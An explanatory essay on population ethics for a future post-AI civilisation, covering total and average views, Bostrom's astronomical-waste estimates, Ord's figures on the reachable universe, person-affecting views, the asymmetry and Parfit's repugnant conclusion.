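# Whether human values favour as many people as possible, and whether to use all the reachable universe

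## The two questions and the terms they use

Population ethics is the part of moral philosophy about choices that affect how many people ever live and who they are. Its usual examples come from family life and public policy. Greaves, in *Population axiology*, mentions whether to have another child, whether to fund condom distribution in the developing world, and how much effort to put into keeping climate change from lowering the number of people the Earth can sustain. The same problems arise at a far larger scale for a civilisation that can leave its planet. If humanity survives the arrival of AI systems much more capable than itself and can send spacecraft to other galaxies, it will have to decide what to do with the matter and energy within reach.

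Two questions come up at that point. The first is whether the goal of creating as many people as possible, or as much total wellbeing as possible, matches what humans value. The second is whether such a civilisation should turn all the matter and energy it can reach into things humans value, whatever those turn out to be.

A person can answer no to the first question and yes to the second. She may care about knowledge, art and very long lives for the people already here, think that ten billion inhabitants are enough, and still want every star to power those projects. The two questions are easy to confuse because a well-known case for expansion rests on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimates of how many lives the stars could support.

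The reverse combination is also consistent, because ranking outcomes from better to worse is a different task from working out what anybody ought to do. Greaves points out that even people who reject consequentialism (roughly, the doctrine that we should always bring about the best outcome) need some ranking of outcomes. They then add limits on how we may pursue the good, or permission to pursue less good than we could. So someone could hold that humans value the greatest total wellbeing, and also that a civilisation has no right to dismantle worlds it did not make.

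### Wellbeing, and where zero lies

In philosophy, wellbeing is whatever is ultimately good for a person, as opposed to what merely helps her get something else. Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) uses wealth as its example of a merely useful good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* divides the standard theories into hedonist theories, desire theories and objective list theories. Hedonists think that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences count. Desire theorists think that your life goes well to the extent that you get what you want. Objective list theorists think that, besides happiness, things such as knowledge, friendship and the appreciation of beauty are good for you whatever your attitude to them.

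A novelist might die happy, believing that thousands of people have read her books, when in fact her publisher pulped every copy. A hedonist has to say that the pulping did not make her life worse. A desire theorist says her life went worse than she thought, because she wanted readers and did not get them. An objective list theorist's answer depends on whether achievement is on the list.

Cases like this are unusual, and in ordinary life the theories mostly recommend the same kinds of help, such as money, education and health. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) call this agreement a contingent fact about the present world. A civilisation able to design new kinds of minds could make beings who live in constant bliss without knowledge or friends, or beings who have every preference satisfied but feel very little. "As much wellbeing as possible" would then mean different things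 under different theories.

Adding up wellbeing also requires a zero point. A life is worth living if its wellbeing is above zero, which means it is good for the person who lives it. When the same people exist in every outcome, the position of zero does not affect which total is higher, because moving it changes every total by the same amount. Once the number of people varies, it determines whether an extra person raises or lowers the total. *Better than nothing*, an article in *Economics and Philosophy*, states that comparing totals across populations of different sizes requires a ratio scale, which has a true zero, as weight does. The usual choice is to give zero to a neutral life, which is neither good nor bad for the person living it.

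Bykvist (2007) argues, in agreement with the philosopher John Broome, that a person who never exists has no level of wellbeing, not even zero. A neutral life therefore can't be defined as one exactly as good for you as never existing. One way around this problem is to compare a life with one that contains no experiences at all.

The neutral point is also hard to place on surveys, which often ask people to rate their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10. Happier Lives Institute notes that if the neutral point is 5, extending the lives of the substantial number of people who report less than 5 would be bad. If it is 0, no life could be bad, even one of constant agony, because nobody can report a score below 0. Any number in between looks arbitrary.

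### Most people, most wellbeing, highest average

A population axiology is a theory that ranks outcomes which differ in how many people exist and how well off they are. It covers everyone who ever lives, so a population can be large because many people live at once or because it lasts a long time. The first question centres on the simplest such theory, the total view, on which one population is better than another exactly when its total wellbeing is greater. If N is the number of people and Q is their average wellbeing, the total view gives an outcome the value N × Q, while the average view gives it the value Q, regardless of N. Total utilitarianism combines the total view with the claim that we should bring about the greatest total wellbeing.

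Greaves observes that when the number of people is fixed, maximising total wellbeing and maximising average wellbeing always favour the same outcomes. Someone who has only thought about helping existing people therefore has no reason to have chosen between these goals. The choice arises when the number of people can change. Both goals differ from a third, headcount maximising, which is to create as many people as possible, either regardless of their wellbeing or provided their lives are worth living.

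Imagine three worlds in which everyone is equally well off.

| World | People | Wellbeing of each person | Total wellbeing | Goal that picks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10 billion | 80 | 800 billion | Highest average |
| Middle | 100 billion | 10 | 1,000 billion | Greatest total |
| Crowded | 1 trillion | 0.5 | 500 billion | Most people |

The crowded world has a hundred times as many people as the small one but less total wellbeing, so in this case "more people is better" does not follow from "more wellbeing is better". That result depends on the numbers chosen. If the crowded world had three trillion people at the same level of wellbeing, its total would rise to 1,500 billion, the highest of the three. On the total view, enough extra people can make up for lower wellbeing per person, which, taken further, leads to what philosophers call the repugnant conclusion.

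Both versions of headcount maximising rank the crowded world first, because its lives, at 0.5, are above zero. If those lives were at −0.5, the version that counts everybody would still rank the crowded world first, but the version that counts only lives worth living would rank the middle world first.

The table also shows that the total view's ranking depends on where the neutral point is set. If zero on the scale is five units too low, a life at 5 is actually neutral. The corrected levels are then 75, 5 and −4.5, and the corrected totals are 750 billion, 500 billion and −4,500 billion. The small world now ranks first on the total view, while the average view's ranking stays the same.

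"People" here can include digital beings as well as biological humans. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that digital beings will probably far outnumber biological ones if a future society creates them in vast numbers, and that some might run for a single task and then shut down. A headcount gives such a short-lived being the same weight as a person who lives for centuries, but a sum of lifetime wellbeing does so only if the two lives contain equal wellbeing.

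### Hedonium and the reachable universe

If hedonism is true, the future with the greatest total wellbeing might contain hardly anyone we would recognise as a person. Shulman (2012), in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, coined "hedonium" for computing hardware arranged to produce the most pleasure per unit of energy, and "dolorium" for its counterpart for pain. He reasoned that if civilisations across the galaxy spent even a modest share of their resources on either, all human and animal life on Earth would count for almost nothing in a hedonistic utilitarian's total. Hedonium is hypothetical, and nobody knows how to make it. Writers in these debates use it as the limiting case of a future built for pleasure alone. Some say "utilitronium" instead, though according to the EA Forum's *Hedonium*, that word can also mean matter arranged to produce whatever a given kind of utilitarian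 thinks ultimately valuable, such as satisfied preferences.

Physics determines how much matter there would be to arrange. The reachable universe is the part that spacecraft leaving Earth could ever get to. It has an edge because the expansion of space is accelerating. The gaps between groups of galaxies keep stretching, so light that leaves Earth today crosses a smaller fraction of them each year and will never reach some galaxies.

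Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts that limit at 16.5 billion light years, measured in present-day distances. The region within it contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5% of those now observable, and between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. Ord calls this region the affectable universe; other writers call it the accessible lightcone or the cosmic endowment.

Those figures are for light, and ships are slower. The distance a ship can cover is proportional to its speed, so the volume it can reach is proportional to the cube of its speed. At half the speed of light, a civilisation could reach an eighth of the region, or about 2.5 billion galaxies. At a tenth of the speed of light, it could reach a thousandth, or about 20 million galaxies.

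Reaching matter also doesn't guarantee being able to use it. Ord notes that dark matter and the thin gas between galaxies make up 98% of all matter, and that we have very little idea how to interact usefully with dark matter and may never be able to gather the gas. The limit on what can be reached depends on the standard model of cosmology, in which the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating. If that model is wrong in certain ways, the number of galaxies within reach has no finite limit. So "all the matter and energy it can reach" could mean very different amounts, though even the smallest is enormous compared with one solar system.

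### What "human values" can mean

The first question asks whether a goal matches what humans value, and the phrase has at least three readings.

The most literal reading of "human values" is what people say they value when asked. Researchers can study this directly with surveys and experiments. The answers may be hasty and may depend on the question's wording, but they are at least evidence about actual people.

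On a second reading, human values are what people would endorse after reflecting with more information, more time, and a chance to notice where their opinions conflict. Similarly, subjective theories of wellbeing, as PhilPapers' *Well-Being* describes them, can count the attitudes you would have under idealised conditions instead of the ones you have now. Nobody can observe the result of such reflection, and different people might well reach different conclusions. If they did, there would be no single set of human values in this sense.

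The third reading is about what is in fact good, whether or not anyone would come to endorse it. Some philosophers doubt that this is separate from what people would endorse after ideal reflection. Others think it is separate, and that a unanimous society can therefore still be wrong.

The readings plausibly diverge on slavery. Moorhouse and MacAskill list it among the moral catastrophes of past societies, and add that the wrongness of such arrangements was often not obvious at the time, even to the victims. A survey in a slave-owning society might have found wide approval. We would like to think its members would have changed their minds on reflection, but most of us think slavery was wrong even if they would not have.

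Moorhouse and MacAskill apply the same thought to the future. They describe a common-sense utopia of a hundred billion people at any time, living on Earth or beyond it, free and wonderfully happy, with a diverse range of cultures to choose from and a restored natural world. They suggest that this society could fall far short of the best achievable future for reasons its inhabitants had no cause to notice, even though it is easy to imagine nearly everyone approving of it. One such reason is its size, because existing people may never ask for a larger society if it would not make them better off.

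The answer to the first question therefore depends on the reading. A poll showing that most people do not want the largest possible population would strongly support answering no on the literal reading. It would be weaker evidence about what those people would think after reflection, and a convinced total utilitarian could accept the poll's results without changing her view of what is good. Conversely, a sound proof of the total view would not show that anybody currently believes it.

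### What "post-singularity" assumes

"Singularity" is a loose name for the point at which AI surpasses human abilities and begins to transform the world very quickly. In the second question, a post-singularity civilisation is one where AI far more capable than humans exists and has not caused a catastrophe, and where people can still choose what happens to the resources within reach. The last condition excludes futures in which humans survive only as bystanders, and futures in which an early scramble for territory has already settled how those resources will be used.

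These questions set aside much of what worries people about AI. Moorhouse and MacAskill distinguish Surviving, the probability that we avoid a near-worthless future this century, from Flourishing, the expected value of the future given that we avoid one. If the failed futures are worth roughly nothing, the expected value of the future is the product of the two. The questions here concern only Flourishing, so a person can have firm views about them while thinking that we are unlikely to avoid a near-worthless future.

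Moorhouse and MacAskill use gambles to define what it means for one surviving future to be "twice as good" as another. A near-best future is more than twice as good as a lesser one if an even chance of the near-best future or near-term extinction is better than the lesser future for certain. So someone who thinks common-sense utopia is worth only a tenth of what a settled universe could be worth should turn down a guarantee of it for a one-in-five chance of a universe settled that well and a four-in-five chance of extinction. Many people will balk at that, and a large part of the two questions is whether they are right to.

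## The argument for filling the reachable universe with people

The best-known case for creating enormous numbers of people is in *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003). Bostrom points out that the stars are already burning and that almost none of their energy benefits anyone. An advanced civilisation could use it to support people with happy lives, so every year before it does so is a loss, which Bostrom tries to estimate.

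### How many lives the stars could support

The main estimate covers only the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxy groups and clusters that includes the Milky Way.

1. The supercluster contains roughly 10¹³ stars.
2. Computers built around one star could perform about 10⁴² operations per second. Computers around all of them could perform 10⁵⁵.
3. A human brain performs about 10¹⁷ operations per second, or fewer. Dividing 10⁵⁵ by 10¹⁷ gives 10³⁸ simulated people alive at any one time.
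4. If each of them lives for a century, a century's delay costs 10³⁸ lives. A century lasts about 3 × 10⁹ seconds, so each second of delay costs about 3 × 10²⁸ lives, which Bostrom rounds to 10²⁹.

The star count is the firmest of these figures, and Bostrom calls even that a rough approximation. The 10⁴² figure comes from an unpublished manuscript by Robert Bradbury and assumes a molecular nanotechnology that does not exist. The brain figure is an estimate of processing power. The argument also assumes that a computer running the right program would have experiences, so that its life could go well or badly, but this is a philosophical assumption that no estimate of processing power can support.

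The estimate is a product, so an error in one input changes the result by the same factor. If simulating a mind took 10²⁰ operations per second, the answer would be 10³⁵ lives per century instead of 10³⁸. That hardly matters for the argument, which depends only on the number being huge. But if simulated people feel nothing, the number of lives that matter drops to zero.

Bostrom therefore adds a second estimate that involves no computers and assumes 10¹⁰ biological humans could live around an average star. The supercluster could then hold 10²³ people at once, and each second of delay would mean more than ten trillion fewer lives. Ten billion is a bit more than the Earth's present population, and Bostrom offers no argument that a typical star could support that many. Light is unlikely to be the obstacle. By Ord's figures, the Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of the sun's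 light, so even a much dimmer star would give off more than enough. It is harder to say whether anyone could build the habitats.

Bostrom also mentions a much larger estimate by the astronomer Milan Ćirković, who put the loss at 10⁴⁶ or more lives per century for the same supercluster. Bostrom sets it aside because it assumes that a civilisation could put all the lost energy to productive use.

The supercluster is a tiny part of the reachable universe. For the 10²¹ to 10²³ stars in Ord's affectable region, the main estimate's method gives 10⁴⁶ to 10⁴⁸ lives per century, and the biological version gives 10³¹ to 10³³ people alive at once. Bostrom used only the supercluster because it was big enough to make his point, and because the more distant a region is, the less sure we can be that nobody else will reach it first.

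### How far ships could get

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, worked through a design for reaching other galaxies to see whether it was plausible. They imagined sending small machines that copy themselves from whatever material they find, rather than ships full of settlers. The part that arrives would weigh about 30 grams, with 500 tonnes as an upper limit. Most of the launch mass is for braking, because a fixed launcher at home provides the initial speed but the probe has to carry the fuel to stop. A probe launched at half the speed of light and braking with nuclear fission would weigh 35 tonnes. One launched at 99% of light speed would need antimatter and would weigh 5 kilograms. They estimate that starting the colonisation of the whole reachable universe would take about six hours of the sun's output.

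Their design assumes that people will eventually be able to do anything that already happens in nature, and that they can automate any task they can perform. An acorn weighs about a gram and builds a tree that makes more acorns, so a tiny self-copying factory breaks no law of physics. Building one that still works after drifting between galaxies for millions of years is a further step.

Sources disagree about whether such probes could reach about 4 billion galaxies or about 20 billion. The larger figure is Ord's, rounded from 17.5 billion, and applies to anything moving at the speed of light. The smaller is Armstrong and Sandberg's, for probes launched at 99% of light speed. The last column below gives their counts at three speeds, as listed in an online summary, *What are the claims arguments made in eternity in six hours*.

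| Launch speed (share of light speed) | Ord's model, speed kept up | Ord's model, coasting | Armstrong and Sandberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.2 billion | 0.3 billion | 0.116 billion |
| 80% | 9.0 billion | 2.1 billion | 0.762 billion |
| 99% | 17.0 billion | 11 billion | 4.13 billion |

The last 1% of speed can't account for the gap, since it adds only about 3% to the volume. Part of the gap seems to come from coasting. Ord notes that the expansion of space slows any ship that isn't under power. His rule that a ship at half the speed of light gets half as far as light assumes that the ship keeps accelerating back to full speed. The third column shows roughly what his cosmological figures imply if the ship coasts after launch instead. Those numbers are about 2.7 times Armstrong and Sandberg's at every speed, which suggests that the rest of the gap comes from a different assumption about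 how many galaxies a given volume contains. Ord warns that this number is uncertain, because there may be many small, faint galaxies that astronomers haven't counted. These would increase the number of galaxies by a much larger share than they would increase the amount of usable matter.

Ord calculates that a civilisation travelling at light speed, or any constant fraction of it, would reach half of the galaxies it could ever reach within 30 billion years and 99% of them within 100 billion. Many stars would still be burning then. But a settlement more than halfway to the edge of the reachable universe could never send anything home, not even a radio signal.

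### What a year of delay costs

Cosmologists call the edge of the reachable region the event horizon. We can still see many galaxies beyond it by the light they gave off long ago (*Encyclopedia of Astrophysics*, 2025).

Measured in present-day distances, the region's radius of 16.5 billion light years shrinks by about one light year each year. A sphere's volume shrinks by about three times the percentage its radius does, so the share of the region lost each year is about 3 divided by 16.5 billion. Ord gives it as one part in 5 billion, or three galaxies a year. His estimates for longer delays are as follows.

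| Delay before setting out | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 1 million years | about 0.02% |
| 10 million years | about 0.2% |
| 100 million years | about 2% |
| 1 billion years | about 20% |
| 10 billion years | about 80% |
| 150 billion years | all but our own local group of 55 |

The percentages are much the same for slower ships, though the absolute losses are smaller. All the percentages depend on the assumption that dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration, keeps a constant density. In one rival model, the expansion would eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and atoms, and a civilisation would have far less time than the table shows.

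Bostrom instead counts the starlight that goes to waste while nobody is there to use it. How much this matters depends on which energy sources a civilisation can use. If it can use only starlight, the light that shines before it arrives is lost. But Ord points out that stars will radiate away less than 0.1% of their mass as light, whereas matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7% of its mass. A civilisation that learned to exploit this could arrive late and still find nearly all its fuel. Its main loss would then be the galaxies drifting out of reach, and "10²⁹ lives per second" would greatly exaggerate what it gives up by waiting.

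### The argument in five premises

Large numbers don't by themselves give anyone a reason to act. To get from what the stars could support to what a civilisation should do, the argument needs something like this:

1. The new lives would be worth living.
2. A life worth living makes the world better.
3. The value of such lives adds up without diminishing, so the trillionth counts for as much as the first.
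4. It makes no difference when a life takes place.
5. Nothing of comparable weight stands against creating these lives.

If all five are true, a civilisation that can fill the reachable universe with people should do so. It should maximise total wellbeing rather than headcount, which leads to the repugnant conclusion, the subject of the next section.

Bostrom spends little time on whether the lives would be good. He says people commonly suppose that even present lives are typically worthwhile, and that a civilisation able to settle a supercluster would probably also be able to give its members at least minimally good conditions. It probably could, but it might not choose to, especially if it created digital beings to do a job and switched them off afterwards. Still, the total is positive as long as the good in these lives outweighs the bad, and only a fairly grim future would make that false.

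Bostrom assumes that a life counts equally whenever it occurs, but says that the argument could survive some discounting of the future. The discounting would have to be very mild. The Virgo Cluster, at the centre of our supercluster, is about 50 million light years away. If we discounted wellbeing by a thousandth of one per cent per year, compounded, a life lived 50 million years from now would count for about 10⁻²¹⁷ of a present one, which would still be negligible after multiplying by 10³⁸. But most philosophers who write about this would reject any such discount, because it's hard to see why someone's pain should matter less merely because it happens later.

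Bostrom estimates how many lives there could be without assuming what makes a life good, so people who aren't utilitarians can use his estimates too. They might think that a good life consists of meaningful relationships, noble character, self-expression and the appreciation of beauty, with pleasure playing only a small part. The stars could support such lives too. These lives might need more resources than simple pleasures do, but even if each one took a million times as much computing as Bostrom allows, there would still be room for 10³² per century.

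Bostrom extends this argument to people who also value things that don't grow in proportion to population. Suppose the value of a population has two parts, one for its diversity, which levels off as the population grows, and one for the wellbeing of its members, which doesn't. Once the population is big enough, wellbeing will dominate. Even if wellbeing had a weight of only one in a trillion, 10³⁸ lives would contribute as much as 10²⁶ lives at full weight. So the argument works for anyone who accepts that some significant part of what matters keeps growing with population, but not for someone who thinks all value eventually levels off.

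Few people would accept without argument that there is no moral objection to filling the reachable universe with people. The project may violate people's rights, and there may be worlds that a civilisation ought to leave alone. Bostrom concedes that views which mix utilitarian and other elements might or might not support his conclusion, depending on what those other elements are.

### Why safety comes before speed

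Bostrom rejects the idea that the argument is a case for hurrying, because a civilisation that rushes may destroy itself and lose its whole future instead of a little of it. He considers the idea because, if each second of delay means 10²⁹ fewer lives, speeding up technological progress by one second would seem to do more good than almost any charity could.

The comparison takes one line of algebra. Let p be the chance of surviving to settle the universe, V the value of doing so without delay, d the delay in years, and T the number of years it would take to lose everything at the present rate. For short delays the expected value is roughly

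p × V × (1 − d/T).

Galaxies last for billions of years. If T is only one billion years, a delay of 10 million years loses 1% of the value. Reducing the risk by one percentage point gains about as much when survival is otherwise close to certain, so Bostrom claims it would justify a delay of over 10 million years. At Ord's rate of one part in 5 billion a year, the figure rises to 50 million years. If survival is in doubt, the figure is higher still, because raising the chance from 50% to 51% increases the expected value by 2%, which would justify a delay of about 100 million years at Ord's rate.

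The size of V does not affect this comparison. Multiplying Bostrom's number of lives by a billion makes the loss from delay a billion times larger, but it does the same to the loss from extinction, so the trade-off between them is unchanged. Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, makes the same point about galaxies slipping out of reach. What matters is the share we lose each year, which is so small that it gives us little reason to hurry.

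Bostrom concludes that a standard utilitarian, who aims to maximise expected wellbeing, should in practice minimise existential risk. He defines this as the risk of an outcome that either wipes out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically limits what it can achieve. A society that survives but never leaves its planet would count as the second. So the case for safety relies on the same five premises as the case for expansion. Someone who rejects those premises will still want humanity to survive, but for reasons other than the 10³⁸ lives.

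### Better for whom?

The argument's main moral premise is that a life worth living makes the world better. People who hold this view informally often add that most new people would have such lives, and that more of a good thing is better than less. They usually say this holds only up to a point, since crowding or scarcity would eventually make new lives bad.

It is plainly better for one person to get more of a good thing, but when the extra good comes from adding people, it's reasonable to ask who it is better for. It's hard to say that it's better for the new people. On the view of Broome and Bykvist from the previous section, someone who never exists has no level of wellbeing, so a new person can't be better off than if they had never existed. Perhaps it's better for the people already here, who may gain friends, customers and scientific discoveries. But then those benefits are the reason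 to add people, and how well the newcomers' own lives go hardly matters, except where it affects the people already here.

Defenders of the total view reply that an outcome can be better without being better for anyone in particular. If we had to choose between an Earth with one inhabitant, who has all its resources, and an Earth with tens of billions of people who all live as comfortably as well-off Americans do now, most of us would pick the second without wondering who benefits. This suggests that we can compare whole worlds as well as individual lives.

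The example gives the premise some support, though less than it might seem. A planet with one inhabitant has no friendship, no families and no culture, and we may be reacting to that. A better test would compare ten billion flourishing people with twenty billion equally flourishing people on a bigger planet. The second world doesn't seem obviously better, at least not in the way curing a disease does.

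Treating wellbeing as something the world should contain more of, no matter whose it is, also has the awkward consequence that people are replaceable. Suppose Alice would live happily to a hundred, but she dies painlessly at fifty and Bob appears in her place with fifty equally happy years ahead of him. Total wellbeing is the same, so if nothing else matters, replacing Alice was neutral. A total utilitarian can point out that real killings cause grief and fear, and that nobody can make a replacement appear. Most people would say these replies overlook the wrong in the case, which is that something terrible happened to Alice.

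### Making people happy and making happy people

The philosopher Jan Narveson gave the classic statement of the opposing view, that we have moral reason to make people happy but not to create happy people. On this view, a couple who decide not to have a child who would have had a wonderful life haven't made the world worse, let alone done anything comparable to letting a child die. The view rests on what Broome calls the intuition of neutrality, that adding a person whose life would be good, or at least whose wellbeing would fall within some range, makes the world neither better nor worse.

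If creating extra people is neither good nor bad, a view called neutrality, then the main reason to fill the universe with people disappears. Creating 10³⁸ new people would add no value, and neither would creating them a century sooner.

The usual defence of neutrality is a person-affecting view, according to which an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone who exists, or will exist whatever we choose. The main objection to these views is the non-identity problem, which Derek Parfit made famous.

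Who gets born depends on very small details. If your parents had conceived a month later, a different egg and sperm would have produced a different child. Large policies change who meets whom, and when, so after a few generations two policies will lead to almost completely different sets of people. Suppose a civilisation can settle a galaxy carefully or carelessly. The careful plan leads to a hundred billion people with wellbeing of 80. The careless plan leads to a hundred billion other people with wellbeing of 10, whose lives are poor but still worth living. None of these future people would exist under both plans, and the people already alive don't care which plan is chosen.

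The careless plan seems clearly worse, yet it is worse for nobody. The people it creates wouldn't have existed under the other plan, so the other plan wouldn't have been better for them. On a strict person-affecting view, therefore, neither plan is better. Bostrom accepts in a footnote that the view has this implication. He writes that our actions might affect which people there will be in the future, but that on a person-affecting view this gives us no general moral reason for action.

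I think most people would take this as a good reason to give up the strict view, but it isn't yet a reason to accept that more people are better. An obvious compromise is that when two outcomes contain the same number of people, the one with higher wellbeing is better, while adding people is neutral. This gives the right answer about the two plans and still offers no reason to fill the universe.

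The compromise runs into an objection that Broome pressed against neutrality in general. Take a world with one existing person, Max, who has wellbeing of 70, and three things that could happen:

| Outcome | Max | Ann |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody new | 70 | does not exist |
| Ann has a modest life | 70 | 10 |
| Ann has a very good life | 70 | 50 |

If adding Ann is neutral in the sense that the world is exactly as good with her as without her, then both outcomes with Ann are as good as the one without her, and so as good as each other. But the outcome where Ann has the very good life is better, because it is better for her and no worse for Max, so this kind of neutrality leads to a contradiction.

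A defender can instead say that a world with Ann and a world without her are not precisely comparable. Neither is better, but they aren't exactly equal either. The same may be true of a career in music and a career in law. This avoids the contradiction, but it lets an extra life cancel out a real loss. Suppose that giving Ann a very good life would lower Max from 70 to 69. If adding her is neutral, we would expect Max's loss to make this outcome worse than having nobody new, but it can't be worse. It is surely better than Ann having a modest life with Max at 70, since she gains 40 and he loses only 1. If it were also worse than having nobody new, then Ann's modest life with Max at 70 would be worse than having nobody new too, which neutrality denies.

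So on this version of neutrality, a civilisation that slightly harmed its existing members to create many flourishing new ones might not have made things worse, although it wouldn't have made them better. That is uncomfortable for someone who became neutral about extra people in order to protect the ones already here. I find it less hard to accept than the claim that the careless plan is no worse than the careful one, but it shows that neutrality is harder to state than Narveson's version suggests.

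### Happy lives and miserable lives

Almost everyone thinks it is bad to create miserable people. If a couple know that any child they conceive now will suffer terribly and die young, they have a strong reason to wait. But most people don't think that the happiness a child would have gives a couple a comparable duty to conceive. Philosophers call this pair of judgements the asymmetry.

If miserable new lives count against an outcome but happy new lives have no weight, expansion makes things worse unless existing people gain enough from it to make up the difference. Any realistic settlement of a million people will contain some whose lives are bad, and so will a settled universe. Suppose 990,000 of the million have wellbeing of 10 and 10,000 have wellbeing of −10. The settlement has a value of 9.8 million on the total view, but −100,000 if the happy lives have no weight.

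It is hard to find a principle that explains both halves of the asymmetry. One proposal is that a happy child isn't better off than if she had never existed, because someone who never exists has no wellbeing to compare with hers. But the same reasoning implies that the miserable child isn't worse off than if she had never existed, so it also removes the reason against creating her. Another proposal is that only complaints matter. If we create the miserable child, she will have a complaint against us, whereas if we don't create the happy child, nobody exists to complain. This treats the two cases differently, but it needs an explanation of why only complaints matter, when the happy child would have plenty to be glad about if she existed.

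It is easier to defend a weaker asymmetry, in which happy lives count in favour of an outcome but suffering counts more. If suffering weighed ten times as much as the same amount of happiness, the settlement above would still have a large positive net value, at 8.9 million. The conclusion would then depend on how common bad lives were and how bad they were.

### If only existing people count

Rejecting the reason to create new people doesn't settle whether to use the reachable universe. Bostrom considers what a utilitarian should do if her obligations are mainly to people who already exist, and the answer depends on whether those people could live long enough to benefit.

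If they can't, human extinction would take an average of about 40 years of life from each of the roughly six billion people alive in 2003, or 240 billion years in total. Bostrom puts this disaster in the same broad range as world poverty, hunger and disease. Preventing it would be very important, but it wouldn't outweigh everything else, and the reachable universe would hardly matter.

Bostrom thinks the calculation changes if there is even a 1% chance that some of us will live long enough to use those resources. Bill Gates doesn't seem vastly happier than many people with far less money, which suggests that material wealth soon stops helping. Bostrom replies that future technology might turn resources into things that stay valuable, such as billions of years of subjective life with greatly expanded mental powers. If so, existing people have a very large stake in using the reachable universe,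 even if no new people are born. Somebody who stays near the Earth could never get anything back from beyond half the radius of the region, but the part within that distance holds about 2 billion galaxies, which is still an enormous amount for one person. Whether anyone could keep benefiting from that much is part of the later question of diminishing returns.

Speed matters much more to the person-affecting utilitarian than to the total utilitarian, who is satisfied if humanity eventually expands. The person-affecting utilitarian needs the people now alive to be there when it happens, so she has to weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the near certainty that they will otherwise die of old age.

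Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, returned to that trade-off in detail. He supposes that people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. If it arrives safely and cures ageing, he assumes everyone's annual risk of death would fall to that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which works out at a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching immediately then increases average life expectancy whenever

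(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

where x is the probability that the launch kills everyone. The condition holds for any x below about 97%.

That compares launching now with never launching. When waiting makes AI safer, the model says to launch once the risk has fallen to a threshold of

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

Here m₀ is the present death rate of 1 in 40 per year, m₁ is the later rate of 1 in 1,400, and r is the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, the threshold is about 19%. The best delay is about eight months if the risk starts at 20%, and a little over nine years if it starts at 50%.

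*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves the interests of possible future people for later work, which might never get done, according to a preface to the online version. Bostrom's 2003 reasoning gives a rough idea of how much counting those people would change the answer. Suppose that each year of waiting loses only one part in 5 billion of the reachable universe, and that research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. Someone who counts future people equally should then wait until the risk has fallen to about two in a billion, which takes around 175 years from a starting point of 20%. If other dangers gave civilisation a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending in each year of waiting, she should launch after about 50 years, at a risk of about 0.1%. No real research programme would keep up such steady progress for that long. Even so, changing only whose lives count lengthens the wait from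 eight months to 50 years.

Bostrom complicates the model by discounting the future, letting extra years matter less to people who already have many, and allowing safety research to speed up once researchers have the finished system to study. He suggests moving quickly to the point where advanced AI is possible and then being ready to pause briefly before deploying it fully. He also lists many ways a badly designed pause could backfire, and says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, reads the paper as mostly in favour of rushing ahead, and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

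There is reason to be suspicious of the 97% threshold even if we count only people who already exist. Bostrom notes that x could also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. Under the same inequality, a launch certain to kill 96 people in every 100 would then be acceptable, since the remaining 4 would gain enough years to bring the average up to 56. Most people would find that monstrous, even if everybody had the same chance of surviving. Limiting our concern to existing people removes the duty to create 10³⁸ more, but we would still be adding up benefits across separate lives, so a large enough benefit to a few could outweigh the deaths of nearly everyone.

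## Whether more people with lower wellbeing can be better

Adding up benefits across separate lives also leads to the repugnant conclusion, which Parfit set out in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). According to this conclusion, for any population of at least ten billion people who all have a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better, other things being equal, even though its members' lives are barely worth living.

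The total view implies this, but someone who finds it absurd can't avoid the problem just by rejecting the total view. Parfit found that other premises, which hardly anyone wants to give up, lead to much the same conclusion.

### The mere addition argument

The argument compares a series of populations, beginning with A.

| Population | People | Wellbeing of each | Average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
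| A | 10 billion | 80 | 80 | 800 billion |
| A+ | 10 billion, plus 10 billion more | 80 and 32 | 56 | 1,120 billion |
| B | 20 billion | 60 | 60 | 1,200 billion |
| B+ | 20 billion, plus 20 billion more | 60 and 24 | 42 | 1,680 billion |
| C | 40 billion | 45 | 45 | 1,800 billion |

Suppose that ten billion new people come into existence on a planet so distant that they don't affect anyone in A. Their wellbeing is 32, so their lives are well worth living. It's hard to see how the result, A+, could be worse than A, since the only change is the addition of people who are glad to be alive.

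B has as many people as A+, all at 60. The half who were better off in A+ each have 20 less, and the half who were worse off each have 28 more. B has a higher total, a higher average and no inequality, so it seems better than A+. If B is better than A+, and A+ is not worse than A, then B can't be worse than A.

The same two moves lead from B to C, and so on. Each round doubles the population and lowers everyone's wellbeing by a quarter. After 16 rounds there are about 655 trillion people with wellbeing of 0.8.

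Strictly, this shows only that the huge population is not worse than A. To show that it is better, we can suppose that the original people gain a little, from 80 to 81, when the newcomers arrive. A+ then looks better than A, because the original people are better off and the newcomers have good lives. B is still better than A+, and therefore better than A.

Anyone who rejects the argument's conclusion has to deny that adding the extra people is harmless, that levelling everyone's wellbeing is an improvement, or that "better than" is transitive.

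The philosopher Larry Temkin has argued that "better than" may not be transitive, so each population in the series could be better than the one before it while the last is still worse than the first. This preserves the judgement about A, but a civilisation that made one improvement after another could end up in a position it would give up resources to leave, and then give up more to go through the series again.

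Somebody could deny the levelling premise by holding that no quantity of lesser goods makes up for losing the best things in life. Parfit himself was drawn to this idea. But the steps can be as small as we like, so at some point a defender of this view would have to call a change bad even though people at the top lost very little and an equal number of worse-off people gained more.

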